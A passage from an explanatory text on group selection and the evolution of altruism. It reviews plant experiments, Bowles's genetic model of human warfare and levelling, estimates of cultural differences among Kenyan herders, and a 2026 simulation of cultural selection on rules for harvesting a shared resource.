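Donohue expected group selection to be strongest in the groups of 20, where plants are closest together, but found no overall effect there. This may be because neighbours affect the middle and the edge of a clump differently, and a single group slope can hide opposite effects on different members. The four plants at the centre did better with short, heavy neighbours, the reverse of the result for groups of eight. *The influence of neighbor relatedness on multilevel selection* (Donohue, 2003) described an earlier experiment that compared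 groups of siblings with mixed groups and gave the same result for plants surrounded by siblings.

Experimentally altering plants gives stronger evidence than regression alone. Donohue describes a 1996 experiment in which Kelly changed the shape of some jewelweeds and found that this affected the fitness of others in their groups. Such experiments can show that a group effect exists, but predicting evolution also requires knowing how heritable the trait is.

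### Genetic differences between human groups

Following many human groups through enough generations for a similar study would take centuries, so researchers often measure F, the share of variance that lies between groups, and calculate how large a benefit altruism would have to provide in order to spread. Under the rule bF > c, the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed 1/F, which is about 2.8 in the two groups of a hundred. Population geneticists write F as F_ST and estimate it from genetic markers.

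Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, collected 13 estimates for recent hunter-gatherers. They ranged from 0.007 among !Kung groups in southern Africa to 0.170 among native Siberian populations. The median was 0.076, which requires a benefit about 13 times the cost. Ten of the 13 estimates require a benefit-to-cost ratio above ten.

This calculation assumes that a group whose members help one another can grow or send out migrants. Bowles made the less favourable assumption that all territory is occupied, so a group can expand only by taking over another group's site. In each generation, every group faces a decisive contest with probability k. A group that loses disappears, while one that survives doubles in size by taking over a vacated site and splits in two. If a is an all-altruist group's chance of surviving a contest minus that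 of a group with no altruists, the slope of group fitness on the share of altruists is 2ka.

Inside the group, altruists lose c. But suppose that members pool a share t of what they obtain and divide it equally. Altruists are then only (1 − t)c worse off than their companions. Bowles calls customs with this effect reproductive levelling, and includes monogamy and the restraint of bullies as well as food sharing. Substituting the two slopes into the Price split shows that in large groups altruism spreads when

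2kaF > (1 − t)c(1 − F).

Bowles estimated k from data on territory. In five hunter-gatherer societies, gains or losses of land averaged 16% per generation. If winners grow by 15% and losers shrink by 15%, their expected sizes differ by 0.3. In a decisive contest the difference is 2, because one group doubles and the other disappears. Gains and losses of land therefore have about the same effect as one decisive contest every 6.7 generations. Including deaths in war would raise the frequency to one every 4.7 generations, but Bowles used the more cautious figure of one every seven generations.

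Bowles based t on studies of who eats the food that hunter-gatherers bring back. People outside the forager's immediate family ate about three quarters of it, and he set t at two thirds. He had no way to estimate a, so he tried 1/2 and 1. With a = 1/2, a group of altruists survives three contests in four and a group without altruists survives one in four.

The table gives the cost that altruism can bear in large groups when k is 1/7 and a is 1/2, as a percentage of baseline fitness. The second column gives the ratio from the simpler rule, bF > c:

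| F | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed if groups can grow | Highest cost with no sharing | Highest cost with two thirds shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 (!Kung groups) | 143 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.02 (an early guess by Sewall Wright) | 50 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.076 (the median) | 13 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.170 (native Siberians) | 5.9 | 2.9% | 8.8% |

Sharing triples the maximum fitness loss to altruists at which altruism can still evolve. Bowles also considered smaller groups of 32 breeding adults, roughly five bands, where altruists noticeably improve their own chances of survival. This raises the maximum loss at the median F from 3.5% to about 5%.

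Researchers measured genetic differences, food sharing and changes in territory, but not how much altruism reduces an altruist's own reproduction or helps a group to survive. The formula also assumes that sharing two thirds of the food removes two thirds of the differences in reproduction, which seems optimistic because a good hunter might share nearly all his meat and still have more children than others. Bowles acknowledges that the estimates are subject to substantial error and that his calculation does not show that people have genes for altruism.

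In a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd wrote that levelling could explain why altruism remained stable in humans, but questioned whether it was enough to explain how altruism began.

### Migration, war and the choice of opponent

The usual objection is that migration makes groups too alike. In a 2012 passage quoted in *Conflict and social evolution* (Collins, 2012), Bowles again argued that migration may not have had this effect among recent hunter-gatherers. But *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) notes that critics consider his estimate of F inflated and that other estimates are much lower. It cites a comparison of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the largest F was 0.002. At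 that value, altruism needs a benefit of 500 times its cost. In Bowles's model, altruism could then spread only if its cost were below 0.1%, even with sharing.

The Congolese figure makes genetic selection between whole ethnic groups look very weak. It does not disprove the estimates for bands of hunter-gatherers, because bands are much smaller and chance makes them diverge faster.

The way a group splits can increase the differences between the resulting groups. When Yanomamö villages in Amazonia divide, close relatives tend to stay together. In one case, researchers estimated that this had the same effect as cutting the village to a quarter of its size. Bowles models a founder of a new group who recognises members of his own type with probability r and otherwise chooses companions at random. The variance between the daughter groups would be p(1 − p)r², where p is the share of altruists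 in the original group, compared with p(1 − p)/n for random groups of n. With r = 0.1, the variance would equal that of random groups of 100. The calculation assumes that founders want companions like themselves, and the genetic data do not show whether altruists behave this way.

The relevant F also depends on which groups compete. Among the Yanomamö, F is 0.027 for villages in the same small cluster and 0.137 for villages across the whole population. With the table's values for contests and sharing, the maximum costs are 1.2% and 6.8%, respectively. Bowles considers the broader kind of estimate appropriate if most competition crosses language boundaries. If groups mainly fight their neighbours, the cancellation effect weakens selection between them, and a median from groups at several levels is too high.

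The evidence on war is also uncertain. Violence caused about 13% of deaths in the archaeological samples, and war caused about 15% in the ethnographic ones. But researchers can rarely tell from bones whether the killer came from another group, and the surviving burials may not be typical of their time. Collins quotes Bowles as saying that some people doubt the theory because they believe war began only after agriculture. The largest fitness loss at which selection still favors altruism in large groups is proportional to k, so if decisive contests happened every 28 generations instead of every seven, the limit at the median F would fall from 3.5% to 0.9%.

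*Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* argues that theories of this kind usually assume conflict between groups is uniquely intense in humans, but chimpanzees behave similarly. Bowles cites an F of 0.102 for one subspecies of chimpanzee, higher than his median for humans. Neither fighting between groups nor genetic variance is therefore enough to explain why humans became more altruistic. His explanation also relies on levelling and on unusually deadly human warfare.

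### Cultural differences between human groups

Migrants bring their genes into a new group but may adopt its customs, so cultural differences between groups can persist where genetic ones disappear. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries, using answers to the World Values Survey as the cultural data. UC Davis' *Altruism* reports that they found the cultural differences to be much greater. They concluded that culture was the better explanation for cooperation in large societies.

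Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* explains that, given the genetic differences between neighbouring countries, altruism would need unrealistically large benefits or small costs. Culture can vary far more between groups than genes do. Language, an extreme example, may perfectly distinguish neighbours who look alike.

To measure cultural differences, Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from four herding groups in northern Kenya (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana) about 49 social norms, including rules about raiding, punishment and family life. Cultural F ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between pairs of ethnic groups, but only from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections within them. Under the simple rule for altruism, the values for ethnic groups require benefits about 5 to 11 times the altruist's loss. Handley and Mathew describe the cultural differences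 as roughly ten times as large as the relevant genetic ones.

*How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* gives an example from Switzerland. French and German speakers on either side of the language border appear to be almost identical genetically. Their cultures still lead them to make different choices about health and having children, despite continuing contact.

A large cultural F does not show that people have genes for altruism. When we apply the Price equation to culture, an individual's fitness is the number of people who acquire the trait from that individual. A norm can spread because other groups copy it, even if nobody dies or has more children. The costs and benefits must then describe the norm's effect on its own spread, for which biological fitness may be a poor substitute.

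Identifying who passed on a cultural trait is also harder than identifying a parent. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people usually combine what they learn from many others with their own experience. If a custom has no clear parent, its offspring are hard to count. We can still measure how the custom's frequency changes, but dividing that change into selection and transmission becomes partly arbitrary.

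*Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes* considers situations in which people need to coordinate or their contributions reinforce one another. In such cases, we cannot call a cultural F large or small without knowing how individual contributions combine. The same was true of the three-member hunt, where cooperators could gain or lose at the same value of F.

### Evidence of selection between cultural groups

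Cultural differences between groups make selection between them possible, but do not show that it is happening. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* explains that an observer must also find that some institutions or habits spread between groups more than others. If a group of lobster fishers benefits from using radios, its neighbours may see the antennas and adopt radios too. A bookkeeping system that they never see is harder to copy, but it can still spread if groups without it fail more often.

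Handley and Mathew tested a prediction of this theory. If competition between culturally different groups favours norms of cooperation, people should be more willing to cooperate with groups whose culture resembles their own. They gave the Kenyan herders 16 short stories in which somebody could help or harm a stranger, and varied the stranger's group. People endorsed cooperation less often as cultural F between the groups increased. According to their statistical model, an increase in F from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the probability of endorsing cooperation.

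Distance might explain this result, because groups that live further apart have less contact. Handley and Mathew found no significant effect of distance after controlling for cultural F, but distance and cultural F had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. Norms about raiding were less closely correlated with distance (0.63) and were the best predictor of cooperation, which supports the cultural explanation.

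The Rendille were an exception. They were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. Handley and Mathew point out that the Rendille are a small group who depend on friendly relations with the stronger Samburu, and suggest that elders may have deliberately encouraged norms of cooperating with them.

Selection between cultural groups could produce this pattern, but the study did not observe that selection. Handley and Mathew recorded what people said about imaginary situations at one time, not which groups grew, shrank or adopted their neighbours' norms. Cooperation may also have come first, since groups that trust each other may meet more often and come to share norms as a result.

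A change in competition is more informative. Handley and Mathew describe a study in which more competition between firms increased cooperation within them, and they consider this the most direct support so far for selection between cultural groups. However, the study did not measure cultural differences between the firms. Workers might cooperate more because their jobs are in danger, even if no cooperative firm expands and nobody copies its customs. Firms also have managers and formal rules, so societies without central authority may respond differently to competition.

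### Selection on rules for using resources

A simulation can record how groups grow and customs are copied, which these field studies did not measure. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) modelled agents that harvest a renewable resource on a grid. Each agent either takes as much as it can or limits its harvest to a sustainable level. It also has a colour that marks its group, and rules about whom to attack, whom to share the resource with and whether to monitor others' harvests. Agents need energy to survive and reproduce, and they sometimes copy the traits of a heavier neighbour.

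Zandee and colleagues compared local and global stocks of the resource. When each location had its own stock and agents could exclude others from it, 98% of the populations survived for 1,000 time steps. When everyone took from a single global stock, every population died out, after an average of 123 steps.

Because the program keeps a record of ancestors, Zandee and colleagues could calculate the two parts of the Price split over time. They counted as an agent's descendants both its offspring and agents that had copied it. An agent that survived also counted as its own descendant. The table shows how often each part favoured restrained harvesting:

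| | Local stocks, first half of the simulation | Global stock, until collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | Positive in 96% of intervals | Negative in 71% of intervals |
| Within groups | Positive in 12% of intervals | Negative in 78% of intervals |

When each group has its own local stock, groups that preserve their resource can outlast groups that exhaust it, even though individuals that take more than their share still do better within their group. When all groups share a global stock, a restrained group leaves food for its rivals, so competition between groups encourages overharvesting just as competition between individuals does.

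For most of the first half of the simulations with local stocks, the between-group part was positive and the within-group part was negative. This means that the group slope in contextual analysis, which is the slope between groups minus the slope within them, was also positive. So restrained groups did not do well merely because they contained individuals that would have done well anywhere, as in the example of sharp eyesight. A positive between-group part alone would not have shown this. But restraint often occurred together with other rules, so these results do not separate its effect from the effects of guarding and monitoring the resource.

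Those rules spread mainly through selection between groups. Over the same period, between-group selection favoured monitoring in 94% of intervals, sharing access only within the group in 87%, and defending the group's boundary only against outsiders in 82%. These three rules represent principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that had long managed shared resources successfully.

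The simulation shows that selection between groups can produce such institutions, but it does not show that the ones Ostrom studied arose this way. Its agents start in ten clusters, which gives cooperation an advantage, and each copies traits from a single neighbour, which avoids Sterelny's problem of unclear parentage. Because the agents cannot foresee a collapse or negotiate an agreement between groups, Zandee and colleagues do not conclude that every global resource will be exhausted. They cite the protection of the ozone layer as a case where people prevented that outcome. To test their explanation in real communities, researchers would need to record harvests, rules and the origins of those rules over several decades for many groups, including those that failed.
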